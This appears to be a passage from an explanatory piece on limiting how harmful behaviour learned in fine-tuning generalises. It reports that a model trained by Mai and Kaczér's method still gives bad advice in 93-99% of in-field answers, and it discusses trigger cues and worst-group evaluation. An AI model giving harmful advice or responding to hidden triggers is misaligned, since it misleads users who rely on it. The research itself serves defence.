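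Exact copies did not help, so the added sentence must be responsible. Everyday situations gave most of the benefit, which suggests that developers don't need to predict the affected subject precisely. This partly answers the worry that nobody can list every case. But the experiment covers only one model, and the test sentences came from the same fields as the training data.

The principle of removing the correlation and not the concept also applies here. With Mai and Kaczér's method, the model still gave bad advice in 93% to 99% of answers when asked for advice in the relevant field, but it no longer did so in response to other requests. The method does not correct the harmful answers, just as rebalancing groups does not correct biased labels, so a developer who wanted safe advice would have to correct those answers directly.

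Reporting results by group is also useful if developers treat the list of groups as incomplete. They can ask each test question with and without cues from the training data and report the worse result, as with worst-group accuracy. A good result would apply only to the cues they tried. Mai and Kaczér's main tests used descriptions of a user's situation, and they warn that their method does not cover triggers such as an output format unless the fine-tuning prompts contain them.
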